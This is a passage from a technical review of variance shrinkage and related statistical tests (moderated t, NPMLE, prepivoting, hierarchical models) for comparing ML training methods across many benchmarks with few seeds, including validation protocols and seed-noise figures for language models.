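3. For each measure, find the probability that this prior would produce a variance at least as large as the one observed. Divide it by the share of measures whose variances really are that large. The result, π, is an estimate of the probability that the measure is not an outlier. The software adjusts these values so that π never rises as the variance becomes more extreme.
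4. Give the measure its own prior degrees of freedom, π × d0 + (1 − π) × d_out. Here d_out is a small number, chosen so that the largest observed variance equals the median of the distribution it implies.

Suppose an experiment has 1,000 measures, with d = 4, d0 = 6 and s0 = 0.5, and its noisiest measure has s = 4. Under the prior, about 5 measures in 100,000 would have an s that large. The method counts the top-ranked measure as half a measure in 1,000, or 50 in 100,000, and dividing the first rate by the second gives π = 0.09. With d_out at about 0.2, the measure's own prior degrees of freedom fall from 6 to 0.8. If its arms differ by 5 points, the standard moderated test shrinks s to 2.6 and gives p = 0.04, while the robust version shrinks s only to 3.7 and gives p = 0.16.

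When there are no outliers, the method reduces to the original moderated test. Each p-value is exact if the measure's variance comes from a prior with the degrees of freedom that the method assigned to it. However, the method bases those degrees of freedom on the observed variance, which weakens this guarantee. Phipson and colleagues use simulations, not a theorem, to show that error rates stay correct overall.

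The method also reduces d0 only for measures with unusually high variances. Winsorizing prevents very low variances from distorting the prior, but a very stable measure still gets the full d0, so the test can miss small, real differences in it.

### Flexible priors

The robust method keeps the inverse chi-squared shape for most measures and makes exceptions for a few. Other methods allow the whole prior to take a different shape. *Variance adaptive shrinkage* (Lu and Stephens, 2016) uses a mixture of inverse chi-squared priors, which keeps the algebra simple. Each component has its own weight, prior variance and degrees of freedom. Given an observed s², the analyst multiplies each weight by the probability density of s² under that component, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The p-value is the weighted average of the components' moderated p-values, using these new weights.

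Ignatiadis and Sen go further and assume no particular shape for the prior. They choose the distribution of σ² that makes the observed variances most probable, which is called the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator (NPMLE). The software lays down a grid of possible variances (300 points in Nandy and colleagues' version) and finds the best probability for each point. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The result is a short list of variances with their probabilities, and the p-value is the average of the known-variance p-values over that list.

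Measure B from the earlier example, with D = 1.6 and s = 0.8, shows how much the shape can matter. Suppose that half of all measures have a true standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half have 2. Given s = 0.8, the probabilities of the two values are 68% and 32%. The known-variance p-values are 0.0001 and 0.33, so the averaged p-value is

0.68 × 0.0001 + 0.32 × 0.33 = 0.105.

With many such measures, limma's formulas would instead fit a single inverse chi-squared prior with d0 = 1.8 and s0 = 0.72, and B's p-value would be just under 0.05, compared with 0.07 from the ordinary t-test. That prior has the wrong shape in this case, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A prior with the right shape gives a more cautious answer than the ordinary t-test, which uses no shrinkage.

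A poorly fitting prior can also produce too few findings. Nandy and colleagues analysed 51,128 stretches of DNA in two groups of three samples, the same design as two arms of three runs. Limma's prior fitted the observed variances poorly and gave 197 findings, while the NPMLE gave 2,525. After they added a curve relating variance to the mean, both versions fitted well and gave about 4,600 findings. On another gene dataset, the poorly fitting prior gave the most findings, so the researchers doubted those findings.

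To detect a bad fit, Nandy and colleagues recommend comparing a histogram of the observed variances with the distribution of observed variances that the estimated prior implies. They advise this rather than judging the prior by its appearance, because Ignatiadis and Sen prove that the p-values depend on the prior only through that implied distribution. The prior can look strange because it is a set of isolated points even when the true distribution is smooth.

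Ignatiadis and Sen also prove that the estimated p-values approach those from the true prior at a rate of nearly one over the square root of the number of measures. In the limit of many measures, their method controls the false discovery rate even if the true variances are fixed numbers rather than draws from a distribution. Individual p-values then lose their usual meaning, because only the average false positive rate over the null measures stays within the stated level.

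Nandy and colleagues extend these results to an NPMLE combined with a fitted curve. Their theorem requires normal scores, independent measures and at least two degrees of freedom. The true variances, divided by the curve, must lie between two fixed positive bounds. True differences also must not be too rare. Over some range of thresholds t, the share of measures with p below t must exceed t/α, where α is the target false discovery rate. At a 5% target and t = 0.001, more than 2% of measures must have p below 0.001. The theorem therefore covers a training method that changes many features, but not one that changes three in 100,000.

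If the curve fits badly, dividing by it leaves extra spread in the ratios. The flexible prior absorbs that spread, so the false discovery rate is still controlled in the limit. But the test is no longer calibrated at each mean score, so it could have too many false positives among low-scoring benchmarks and too few among high-scoring ones. To avoid this, Nandy and colleagues propose a second method that estimates the joint distribution of means and variances without a curve. When the summary takes only a few values, they instead estimate a separate prior for each group of measures.

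### Arms with unequal variances

All the methods so far combine the two arms into one variance estimate for each measure. A new training method might change both the average score and how much scores vary between seeds, and the combined estimate would then be wrong for both arms.

When two arms have different variances, the effect of pooling them depends on whether the arms have the same number of runs. Suppose that arm A has a true variance of 4 and arm B has 1. With three runs of each, the pooled formula still gives the right standard error on average, although the estimate has about three effective degrees of freedom instead of four. With three runs of A and nine of B, the pooled estimate comes mostly from B. The true variance of the difference is 4/3 + 1/9 = 1.44, but the formula gives 0.71 on average, so the standard error is about 30% too small.

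Welch's t-test, the usual remedy, estimates the two variances separately and adjusts the degrees of freedom, but the adjustment is only approximate when there are few runs. For a single measure, classical results show that no reasonably smooth test of the usual form has a false positive rate of exactly 5% at every ratio of the two variances. *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing* proposes two methods that work around this limit by using many measures to estimate which ratios are common.

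The first method uses only the ratio λ of the two true variances. If λ were known, the two sample variances could be put on a common scale and combined, giving an ordinary t-test with the combined degrees of freedom of both arms. The method estimates the distribution of λ from the observed ratios of all measures, again by NPMLE. For each measure, it then averages the t-test p-values over λ, weighting each value of λ by its probability given that measure's observed ratio. This corrects for unequal variances but does not make up for having few runs, since with three runs per arm every p-value in the average still comes from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

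The second method estimates the joint distribution of both variances and averages over pairs of variances. It shares information about the size of the variances as well as their ratio, so it can lower the thresholds as the moderated t-test does, and it usually finds more true differences. Both methods assume normal scores. If the ratios or pairs come from a common distribution, the p-values from both methods become uniform as the number of measures grows and the number of runs stays fixed. The ratio method also has a guarantee when the ratios are fixed numbers, but this guarantee limits only the average error rate over the null measures.

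### Prepivoting: the same ranking with a different reference

Unlike the methods with flexible priors, Ignatiadis and Roquain's variant of the moderated t-test has a guarantee for a finite number of measures. It assumes nothing about how the true variances are distributed. The variant still ranks measures by the moderated t, but it computes p-values by comparing that statistic with values from transformed data instead of with the t distribution. The transformations are ones that would make no difference if the arms were equivalent. This second calibration of a statistic that already has a reference distribution is called *prepivoting*.

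For runs paired by seed, where each measure has a handful of within-seed differences, one version works as follows:

1. Calculate the average squared difference for each measure, which stays the same if any difference changes sign. Estimate d0 from the ratio of the upper to the lower quartile of these averages, and s0² from their median.
2. Calculate every measure's moderated t with these values.
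3. Apply every combination of sign flips to every measure and recalculate the moderated t each time.
4. The p-value of a measure is the share of all these recalculated values, pooled over all measures, that are at least as large in absolute value as its own. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values.

The proof depends on the first step. Sign flips cannot change the estimates of d0 and s0², so the rule for scoring measures is the same for the real data and every flipped version. The proof would not hold with limma's usual estimates, which do change under sign flips.

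Ignatiadis and Roquain prove that the false discovery rate is at most 1.93 times the target. A modified version with slightly larger p-values keeps it at or below the target. Both results require the measures to be independent. The sign-flip version also requires that flipping signs leave the distribution of the null differences unchanged, which is true of independent differences symmetric about zero. Another version replaces sign flips with rotations, which mix a measure's differences while keeping their sum of squares fixed. It requires a stronger symmetry condition, which normal data with equal variances satisfy. For two unpaired arms, the method rearranges the arm labels or applies rotations that preserve the overall mean. Both options require the scores to have the same distribution in both arms, so the guarantee would not hold if the variances were unequal.

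Pooling over measures is necessary for the information borrowed from other measures to affect the p-value. If each measure were compared only with its own flipped versions, the moderated t would rank those versions exactly as the ordinary t does, because flipping signs doesn't change the sum of squares, and with that fixed, both statistics depend only on the size of the mean. With rotations instead of flips, the p-value would be exactly that of the ordinary t-test.

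Pooling also allows much smaller p-values, but the comparisons always include the untransformed data and their mirror images. The procedure therefore cannot declare any difference real at a false discovery target below the smallest p-value of the ordinary sign-flip or permutation test. This limit is 6.25% with five pairs and 3.1% with six, or 10% with two arms of three runs and 2.9% with two arms of four. Rotations have no such limit because there are infinitely many of them.

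When few rearrangements are available, the paper suggests another procedure, Selective SeqStep+. It counts the measures whose real arrangement scores higher than every alternative, and uses the number of measures where an alternative scores highest to estimate how many of those are false. With a single alternative and a 10% target, it reports either no findings or at least ten. The result can also depend on which alternative is chosen. On 286 protein forms measured in six donors, nine of the ten possible choices gave no findings at a 10% target and the tenth gave 24.

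The rotation version loses little power compared with limma. Ignatiadis and Roquain compared two types of immune cell in the DNA-marking data, and ordinary t-tests found 4 differences, limma 3,023 and rotations 3,033. They also prove that when true differences are rare and limma's model holds, rotations find as many of them in the limit as a test that uses the true prior, while ordinary t-tests find almost none at the same signal strength. With d = 4 and d0 = 6, if true differences became a thousand times rarer, they would need to be about 5.6 times larger for ordinary t-tests to detect them as well as before, but only twice as large for the moderated test.

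### Shrinking the differences instead

These methods, like the moderated t-test, do not correct the estimated differences for selection. Hierarchical models address this by putting a shared prior on the differences themselves. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) develops one for comparing two classifiers on several data sets.

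The model assumes that each data set's true difference in accuracy, δ, comes from a Student t distribution whose centre, width and tail weight are estimated from all the data sets together. Each standard deviation has a fixed, very wide uniform prior, so one data set's variance has essentially no influence on the estimate of another's. The moderated t-test instead shares information about variances but not about differences.

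The repeated scores come from cross-validation, which trains on overlapping parts of the data, so they are not independent. Corani and colleagues account for this with a correlation ρ of one over the number of folds (the parts the data are split into). In the standard test with this correction, the variance of the mean is s² × (1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ)), where n here is the number of scores. With ten repeats of ten folds, the standard error is 3.5 times what it would be for 100 independent scores. Runs from independent training seeds would not need the correction.

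The model predicts the difference between two classifiers on a future data set and gives the probability that one will be better, that the other will, or that they will be within one percentage point of each other. Researchers can therefore conclude that two methods are practically equivalent, which they cannot do from a non-significant p-value in a t-test.

The model also gives more accurate estimates of the individual differences. In a simplified version, with normal distributions and a known standard error SE, the shrunken estimate is

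w × D + (1 − w) × δ0, with w = σ0²/(σ0² + SE²),

where δ0 and σ0 are the mean and standard deviation of the true differences. Suppose that δ0 = 0.5 and that σ0 and SE are both 1, so w = 0.5. The average squared error then falls from 1 to 0.5. Corani and colleagues prove that shrinkage also lowers the average squared error with correlated cross-validation scores. To do so they assume a known variance common to all data sets, but no particular distribution for the true differences.

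That improvement is an average, and shrinkage makes the estimates for exceptional measures worse. If one benchmark has a true difference of 5 points, its shrunken estimate will be 2.75 on average, and its expected squared error will rise from 1 to 5.3. The estimate is shrunk because the benchmark's own runs are not enough to determine whether its large difference is real or due to chance. Under this prior, an observed difference of 5 is about 160 times more likely to combine a true difference of 2.75 with an error of 2.25 than to be a true difference of 5 with no error. Shrinking is therefore right for most measures with an observed difference of 5, though not for the rare measure that really is exceptional. Overall, shrinkage reduces the expected error for about 92% of measures and increases it for the rest, whose true differences are all more than 1.7 points from the average.

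The Student distribution reduces this effect. When its tails are heavy, very large true differences are less improbable, so the model shrinks its estimates of them less. But the tail weight has to be estimated from the data, and ten benchmarks provide little evidence about how often exceptional ones occur.

Shrinking variances and shrinking differences both pull exceptional measures toward the rest. Variance shrinkage only makes their intervals too wide or too narrow, while shrinking the differences moves the estimates themselves. Shrinking the differences makes sense for predicting how large an effect will be in a repeat of the experiment, or for comparing two methods overall, but it is riskier for finding the one capability that a training method damaged. Ignatiadis and Sen prove a false discovery guarantee for their own method when the true values are fixed, but they know of none for methods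 that put a prior on both differences and variances.

### Choosing between the methods

All of these tests of separately trained arms assume independent runs, and every false discovery guarantee above also assumes independent measures.

| Method | What the measures share | What it assumes | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | Nothing | Normal scores, equal variances in both arms | One named benchmark, or many runs |
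| One pooled variance | A single variance | As above, and all measures equally variable | Very few measures with good reason to expect equal variances |
| Moderated t-test | One prior for all variances | Normal scores, equal variances in both arms, inverse chi-squared prior | Many similar measures and few runs |
| limma-trend | A curve and a prior around it | As for the moderated t-test, with a correct curve and a mean score uncorrelated with the difference | Variance clearly changes with the mean score or another known quantity |
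| Robust moderated t-test | A prior fitted mainly to typical measures | An inverse chi-squared prior for most measures, with a few noisy exceptions | A few measures are far noisier than the rest |
| Mixture prior or NPMLE | A prior of flexible shape | Normal scores, equal variances in both arms, many measures | The histogram of variances does not fit limma's prior |
| Unequal-variance methods | The distribution of variance ratios, or of variance pairs | Normal scores, many measures | Arms differ in variability, especially with unequal numbers of runs |
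| Prepivoting | A ranking rule and a pooled reference distribution | Null data unchanged in distribution by sign flips, relabelling or rotations | A guarantee is needed for a limited number of measures, or the variance prior is doubtful |
| Hierarchical model of differences | The distribution of true differences | True differences come from one population | Estimating effect sizes, or judging whether two methods are practically equivalent |

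## Tests of shrinkage where the true answer is known

The guarantees for these methods depend on assumptions that real data rarely meet exactly, so researchers also test the methods on data where they know which differences are real. They usually simulate the data so that they can set the true variances and differences. They can also use biological samples whose contents they partly know, or compare an estimate from a few observations with a much more accurate one from many.

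### Simulations that follow the model

Smyth simulated 15,000 genes, 300 of which truly differed between two arms of three replicates each, leaving four degrees of freedom per gene. He generated 100 data sets for each of three priors. With d0 = 1, the true variances differ widely between genes. With d0 = 4, the prior and the gene's own data should get equal weight. With d0 = 1,000, the true variances are almost identical. He estimated the prior separately from each data set, then ranked the genes in several ways.

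The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen gene with a real difference ranks above a randomly chosen null gene. It also shows how many of the top 100 genes would be false positives, calculated from the t distributions in his model.

| Ranking by | AUC, d0 = 1 | AUC, d0 = 4 | AUC, d0 = 1,000 | False in top 100, d0 = 1 | False in top 100, d0 = 4 | False in top 100, d0 = 1,000 |
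|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 0.688 | 0.748 | 0.771 | 95 | 70 | 28 |
| Ordinary t | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Moderated t | 0.753 | 0.759 | 0.771 | 64 | 52 | 28 |

The AUC gains are small because most of the simulated differences were small. Even a test using the true variances would have an AUC of only about 0.77. The top of the list, which most people act on, improves much more. The moderated t also never does worse than the better of the other two rankings, because it estimates from the data how much to pool. When the correct weight on the prior was 0.5, the estimated weight averaged 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.005. An experiment with ten benchmarks could not estimate the weight nearly as accurately, and Smyth's simulation doesn't cover that case.

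Smyth's simulation measured rankings but not false positive rates, which Phipson and colleagues measured in 1,000 simulated data sets for d0 of 2, 4 and 10. Each data set had 10,000 null genes and two groups of three samples. At a threshold of 5%, the moderated test's actual rate was between 5.00% and 5.02%. At 0.1%, it was between 0.100% and 0.102%, and the robust version's highest rate was 0.103%. With this many measures, estimating the prior adds almost no false positives. But these rates are averages over all genes, so they don't show the excess of false positives among unusually noisy measures.

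Ignatiadis and Roquain measured both power and the false discovery rate. They simulated 5,000 measures with d0 = 10, of which 2.5% truly differed, and repeated this 500 times with a false discovery target of 10%. Each measure had between 3 and 13 paired differences, like those from runs paired by seed. With normal noise, every method roughly met the target. Limma found nearly as many true differences as a procedure given the true prior, and ordinary t-tests found fewer. Sign-flip tests run separately on each measure found nothing with fewer than 13 paired differences.

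### Simulations that break the model

In the same study, Ignatiadis and Roquain replaced the normal noise with uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value between two limits. Ordinary t-tests and limma then exceeded the 10% target. The procedure that used normal formulas with the true prior also exceeded it, so the error came from assuming normality, not from estimating the prior.

Uniform noise causes false positives because several values can easily fall close together near the same limit, which gives a mean far from zero and a very small variance. Normal noise does this much more rarely. By calculation, an ordinary t-test on five uniform differences gives about nine times as many false positives as it should at extreme thresholds. Shrinkage was not enough to prevent this excess.

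The rotation version of prepivoting was less affected. Its false discovery rate met the target with three or five differences, exceeded it with seven or more, and levelled off at around 16%. The sign-flip version's rate stayed below 10% throughout, as its theory predicts for uniform noise, which is symmetric about zero.

Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, had the opposite effect, making limma and ordinary t-tests too cautious. With five or more differences, both the sign-flip version and Selective SeqStep+ found more true differences than the procedure that used normal formulas and the true prior. Both methods rank the measures by the moderated t, so that ranking was still useful even though limma's p-values were poorly calibrated.

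The prior can also have the wrong shape. Ignatiadis and Roquain cite simulations by Ignatiadis and Sen confirming that a badly fitting prior can make limma err in either direction.

Phipson and colleagues tested a more specific failure by making 250 of their 10,000 genes far more variable than the rest. They also gave 500 other genes real differences. The robust test put fewer false findings in its top 500 and had higher power than the standard test, and its advantage grew with d0. Without the noisy genes, the two tests were indistinguishable. This is good evidence against relying on the standard estimate of d0 when a few measures are very noisy, but it is an easy test for the robust method, which assumes outliers of just this kind. No gene was both noisy and truly different, and the published false positive rates cover only the data without outliers. (The paper also gives the prior variance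 inconsistently, with s0 = 0.2 in the text and s0² = 0.4 in a caption. This would not change the false positive rates, but it would change the power.)

Unequal variances distort tests most when the arms also differ in size. *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing* simulated 5,000 measures, a tenth of them truly different, and repeated the simulation 50 times with a 10% target. Arm A had three runs and was typically about twice as variable as arm B, which had three to nine. The ordinary equal-variance t-test exceeded the target when arm B had four or more runs, and Welch's test did so when it had five or more. The Behrens–Fisher test, a more cautious classical method, met the target but found almost none of the true differences. Both of the paper's own methods met the target and found many more, and the one that models both variances usually found the most.

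As in the earlier example of three runs against nine, the pooled variance came mostly from the arm with more runs, which also had the lower variance. If the smaller arm had had the lower variance, the equal-variance test would have been too conservative. The comparison leaves out limma, which starts from the same pooled variance and should be vulnerable in the same way. Training the same number of runs in each arm avoids most of this problem and has no statistical drawback.

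When the true variances were equal, the two-variance method still had the highest power, and the method based only on variance ratios did about as well as the ordinary t-test. Allowing for unequal variances therefore did not reduce power with 5,000 measures. This result can't be assumed to hold with ten benchmarks, because the method would have to estimate a whole distribution of variance pairs from so few.

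### Real gene data

Real data have realistic noise, but the true answer is usually only partly known. The 16 deliberately altered genes described earlier are the clearest case, but a small one. Smyth's comparison of eight mice lacking the gene ApoAI with eight normal mice offers a partial check. ApoAI ranked first, and other work had confirmed all of the top eight genes. But with 14 degrees of freedom per gene, the moderated and ordinary t-tests mostly agree, so this result provides little evidence about experiments with three runs per arm.

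The mouse experiment with a hidden sex difference is a more informative test. Phipson and colleagues compared immune cells from four normal embryos and three with a mutation. Two of the mutant embryos turned out to be female, and the other five embryos were male. Both the standard and robust tests found 286 gene probes significant. Another 26 were significant only in the standard test, and these tended to be linked to sex or haemoglobin. A further 30 were significant only in the robust test, and many of them looked relevant to the mutation.

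A training experiment could go wrong in the same way. If two of three runs in one arm used a different software version, some measures would vary within that arm and differ between arms. The robust test is less likely to report these measures as different, but only because they vary within the arm. If all three runs had used the different version, the variance within arms would be normal and no test could separate the effect of the version from that of the training method.

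Ignatiadis and Roquain tried Selective SeqStep+ on 286 protein forms from pancreatic tissue with and without a treatment. Shrinkage changed the result for one form of the immune protein beta-2 microglobulin. This form rose in all six donors, by between 0.94 and 2.48 on a log scale. Its ordinary p-value was 0.00098, but it needed one below 0.00017 to be declared real on its own among 286 tests at a 5% false discovery target. The rotation version gave a p-value of 0.00016, and limma also declared the form real.

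Most comparisons on real data only count findings, which is weaker evidence. In three comparisons of immune cells from the DNA-marking data, limma found 627, 0 and 1,478 differing sites, while the rotation version found 815, 12 and 1,723. Ignatiadis and Roquain suggest that limma was too cautious there because its prior did not fit. *Empirical partially Bayes two sample testing* compared five COVID-19 patients with three healthy people and found 260 differing genes with the two-variance method, against 4 with the ordinary t-test. Such counts are stronger evidence when a simulation with similar data shows that the method controls its error rate.

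### Tests on language models

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tests shrinkage on language models, using a large data set as the source of truth. It estimates how accurately the models answer questions on narrow topics by shrinking each topic's raw accuracy toward a prediction from a regression that also uses the other topics. As in the hierarchical model of differences, the raw value gets less weight when it is noisier. Its weight is A/(A + σ²), where σ² is the sampling variance of the raw accuracy and A is the typical squared error of the predictions. If the predictions are typically off by 10 points (A = 0.01) and accuracy is near 50%, the raw accuracy gets 29% of the weight with ten questions (σ² = 0.025) and 80% with 100 questions.

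The researchers evaluated four small open models. They drew small samples of questions from each data set, 1,000 times in all, and compared every estimate with the accuracy on the full data set. On the multiple-choice data sets, the mean squared error of the shrunken estimates was on average 30% lower than that of the raw accuracies and 20% lower than that of the regression alone.

Shrinkage increased the mean squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016 on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Most topics had plenty of questions, so the raw accuracies were already precise. The regression also predicted those accuracies badly.

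The 95% intervals for the shrunken estimates were about 20% narrower than the usual ones. On most data sets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, but not always 95%. Mean squared error was 30% lower, which means typical errors were about 16% smaller, so the intervals seem to have narrowed slightly more than the errors.

This study shrinks accuracies, not variances. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to variance shrinkage. Its goal is to measure a model's average score precisely with a fixed number of sampled answers. A problem that the model solves with probability p has variance p(1 − p) per answer, so extra samples help more on problems where p is near one half. The method samples a few answers to every problem to estimate each problem's variance, then allocates the remaining samples in proportion to the square root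 of that estimate.

If each problem were judged alone, one with four correct answers out of four would have an estimated variance of zero. The method instead assumes that the values of p for all problems on a benchmark come from one beta distribution, and it estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the first-round answers. Suppose most problems are either very easy or very hard for the model, as in a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5. The expected variance is then 0.075 for a problem with four correct answers and 0.208 for one with two, so the problem with four gets 60% as many further samples as the problem with two. If most problems are close to 50%, with both parameters at 4.5, the expected variances are 0.210 and 0.232, and the allocations are nearly equal. The spread of the beta distribution has the same role as d0 in the moderated t-test.

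Shen and colleagues tested this on 107 combinations of a benchmark and a fixed model, using 1,024 answers per problem to establish the true values of p. At an average of eight answers per problem, their method reduced the variance of the benchmark score to 87.2% of the variance under equal sampling. At an average of 64, it reduced the variance to 66.4%, and equal sampling would need about 96 answers per problem to match that. Perfect knowledge of every p would have reduced the variance to about 40%. The method did worse than equal sampling on one combination, by at most 2.4%.

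Those percentages overstate the benefit of sharing information because they include the benefit of adapting the allocation at all. A version that gave each problem a separate prior is the more relevant comparison. The shared prior did better than that version on average, even though Shen and colleagues picked the best separate prior with hindsight.

One study varied the choice of questions and the other varied the sampled answers, but neither retrained a model with a new seed. Variance between seeds could behave quite differently. For example, the variance of a right-or-wrong answer follows directly from p, but no such formula gives the variance of a benchmark score between training runs.

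### A validation protocol for training seeds

The same approach would work for training seeds if there were enough repeated runs to use a few as a typical experiment and the rest to establish the true answer. The protocol below assumes 20 runs in each of two arms, all scored on the same measures. Its illustrative numbers assume normally distributed scores and the invented prior used earlier, with d0 = 6 and s0 = 0.5 points.

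Every split has to keep each run whole. If half of a run's test questions went into the estimate and half into the check, both halves would share that seed's strengths and weaknesses, and their close agreement would only show that the questions were similar. Neighbouring checkpoints and repeated evaluations of one network have to stay together for the same reason. The analyst must also re-estimate d0 and s0² from the selected runs in each split, because a prior estimated from all the runs would contain information from the held-out ones.

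**Held-out variances.** Take three runs from each arm and calculate a variance estimate v for every measure by each method under test. Then calculate the ordinary pooled variance h² from the remaining 17 runs in each arm. Even with 32 degrees of freedom, h² has a standard error of about 25%, so it is not quite the truth. A suitable score gets around this:

log v + h²/v, averaged over measures and splits.

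For a fixed v, the expected value of this score is log v + σ²/v, which is lowest when v equals the true variance σ². The score is linear in h², and h² comes from different runs, so its error averages out and doesn't favour any method. In the illustration, the ordinary variances would score 0.73 above the lowest possible value, the best single variance for all measures (complete pooling) 0.23, and the shrunken variances 0.15. A test that compared shrinkage only with ordinary variances would not show how well complete pooling does.

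An A/A test splits six runs from one arm into two groups of three and tests every measure for a difference. Any significant difference is a false positive, so the share of measures that show one should match the chosen threshold. The analyst should also report this share separately for the measures with the largest held-out variances, where the moderated test is likely to produce too many false positives. The A/A tests should cover both arms, because the scores may be closer to normally distributed in one than in the other.

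**Interval coverage.** A/A tests add nothing here, because an interval misses the true difference of zero exactly when the test gives a false positive. Coverage needs the two real arms. The analyst calculates an interval from three runs per arm and checks it against the difference between the 17 held-out runs per arm. That difference has its own error, so the standard error must become

s̃ × √(2 × (1/3 + 1/17)),

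which widens the interval by 8.5%. Without this correction, a perfectly good 95% interval would contain the held-out difference only about 93% of the time.

**Planted differences.** To measure power, the analyst adds a known amount to some measures in one group of an A/A split, which leaves the variances unchanged. For a typical measure with a true standard deviation of 0.5 points, the ordinary t-test detects a planted difference of 1.2 points at the 5% level about 60% of the time, and the moderated test detects it about 76% of the time. For an unusually stable measure with a true standard deviation of 0.1, the ordinary test detects a planted difference of 0.5 points almost every time, and the moderated test detects it less than 1% of the time. The protocol should include differences of a fixed number of points as well as differences proportional to each measure's standard deviation. Proportional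 differences alone would be tiny for stable measures and would hide the failures that matter most for those measures.

**Stability of rankings.** The analyst ranks the measures using three runs per arm, ranks them again using different runs, and counts how many measures appear in both top-20 lists. A stable ranking is not necessarily correct, since an alphabetical list would also be stable. The analyst therefore also checks how often the first top 20 differ between arms in the same direction in the held-out runs, and how much smaller those differences are. The decrease measures how much selection exaggerated the largest differences.

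### The limits of reusing runs

A few runs provide an enormous number of A/A splits. With 20 runs, there are 1,140 ways to choose the first group of three and 680 ways to choose the second from the remaining 17. The order of the groups doesn't matter, so the number of splits is

1,140 × 680/2 = 387,600.

But each split uses six runs, so at most three splits can have no run in common.

| Runs in the arm | Possible three-against-three splits | Splits that share no run |
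|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,100 | 1 |
| 20 | 387,600 | 3 |
| 50 | 158,907,000 | 8 |
| 100 | 11,920,524,000 | 16 |

Two splits picked at random from the 387,600 share at least one run 92% of the time, so an error bar that treated them all as independent experiments would be far too narrow. Averaging over all of them still helps. By a standard result for averages of this kind, the average has at most 6/20 of the variance of a single split, which makes it at least as informative as 3.3 independent splits and possibly considerably more so.

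A better error bar comes from leaving out one run at a time. The analyst recalculates the false positive rate 20 times, each time using only splits that avoid one particular run. If r(i) is the rate without run i and r̄ is the mean of the 20 rates, the standard error is

√((19/20) × Σ(r(i) − r̄)²).

Each recalculation has 271,320 splits available, but a random sample of several thousand is enough.

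Having many measures only partly makes up for having few runs. If 1,000 measures were independent, three separate splits would give 3,000 tests and estimate a 5% false positive rate with a standard error of 0.4 points. But measures from the same runs tend to be correlated, so their false positives occur together. If the correlation between any two measures' false positives were just 0.05, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the analyst could not tell a 5% rate from an 8% one. Adding more benchmarks to the same 20 runs would barely reduce this error. The analyst would need more runs, or similar collections of runs from other training methods.

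## Benchmark scores from repeated training runs

The possible benefit of shrinkage in a benchmark comparison depends on d0, which reflects how much the true between-seed variance differs across benchmarks. Measuring that variation takes many training runs of the same recipe. Few groups can afford this for large models, so most of the evidence comes from small models or from substitutes for retraining that need less compute.

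### Collections of repeated runs

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 copies of BERT-Base, an early Google language model, each trained with different initial weights and data order. It also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a resampling method for studies with several trained models and limited test data. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) trained models of 7 billion parameters from several seeds. It argues that a new training data set should count as better only if the gain exceeds the variation between seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an open family of language models built for research, to give ten seeds at each of five sizes. It found training largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

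*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) explains some of this variation. Networks trained from different seeds make mistakes on different test examples, so their accuracy varies on any finite test set, but it varies much less on the whole population of possible examples. BERT-Large was an exception, with real differences in quality between runs. The paper also shows that the two arms of a comparison may have unequal variances. Removing data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) lowered average accuracy about as much as removing 80% of the training data, but it produced far more variation between runs.

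*Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (Huang, 2026) has the clearest figures for seed variance. Huang trained three types of image classifier on three data sets, 50 times each. With 50 runs, each standard deviation is accurate to about 10%.

| Standard deviation between runs, in points | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
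| ViT-Tiny | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Treating the nine cells as nine measures and applying Smyth's formulas gives a d0 of about 2.5. Nine values are far too few to estimate d0 precisely, but they show that the standard deviation can vary fivefold among quite similar image tasks. The ratio between architectures also changes with the data set. ConvNeXt-Tiny is the most stable of the three on CIFAR-10 and the least stable on Tiny-ImageNet, where its variance is 6.5 times that of ResNet-18. A comparison of ConvNeXt-Tiny and ResNet-18 would therefore violate the assumption of equal variances on Tiny-ImageNet but roughly satisfy it on another data set.

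### How much noise differs between language benchmarks

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the widest set of per-benchmark figures for language models. It defines *seed noise* as the standard deviation of scores over runs with different initial weights, after averaging each run's last few checkpoints. *Data-order noise* is the same quantity for runs that differ only in the order of the training data. *Checkpoint noise* is the standard deviation of scores over the last checkpoints of a single run. The paper divides each by the mean score so that benchmarks on different scales can be compared. Its *signal* is the largest score gap between any two models trained with similar amounts of compute, also divided by the mean score.

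To see how the types of noise relate, they trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. This took 23,000 GPU hours. Benchmarks with high checkpoint noise also tended to have high seed noise (R² = 0.82) and high data-order noise (R² = 0.86). They therefore used checkpoint noise, which requires no extra training, for larger models.

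The published figures for individual benchmarks measure checkpoint noise over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The table shows eight of these benchmarks, and its last column converts the 13-billion-parameter model's noise into points. The conversion uses scores calculated from the paper's prediction errors, which the paper reports both in points and as a share of the true score.

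| Benchmark | Noise relative to mean score, 1.5B model | 13B model | 32B model | 13B model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.25 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.31 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.91 |
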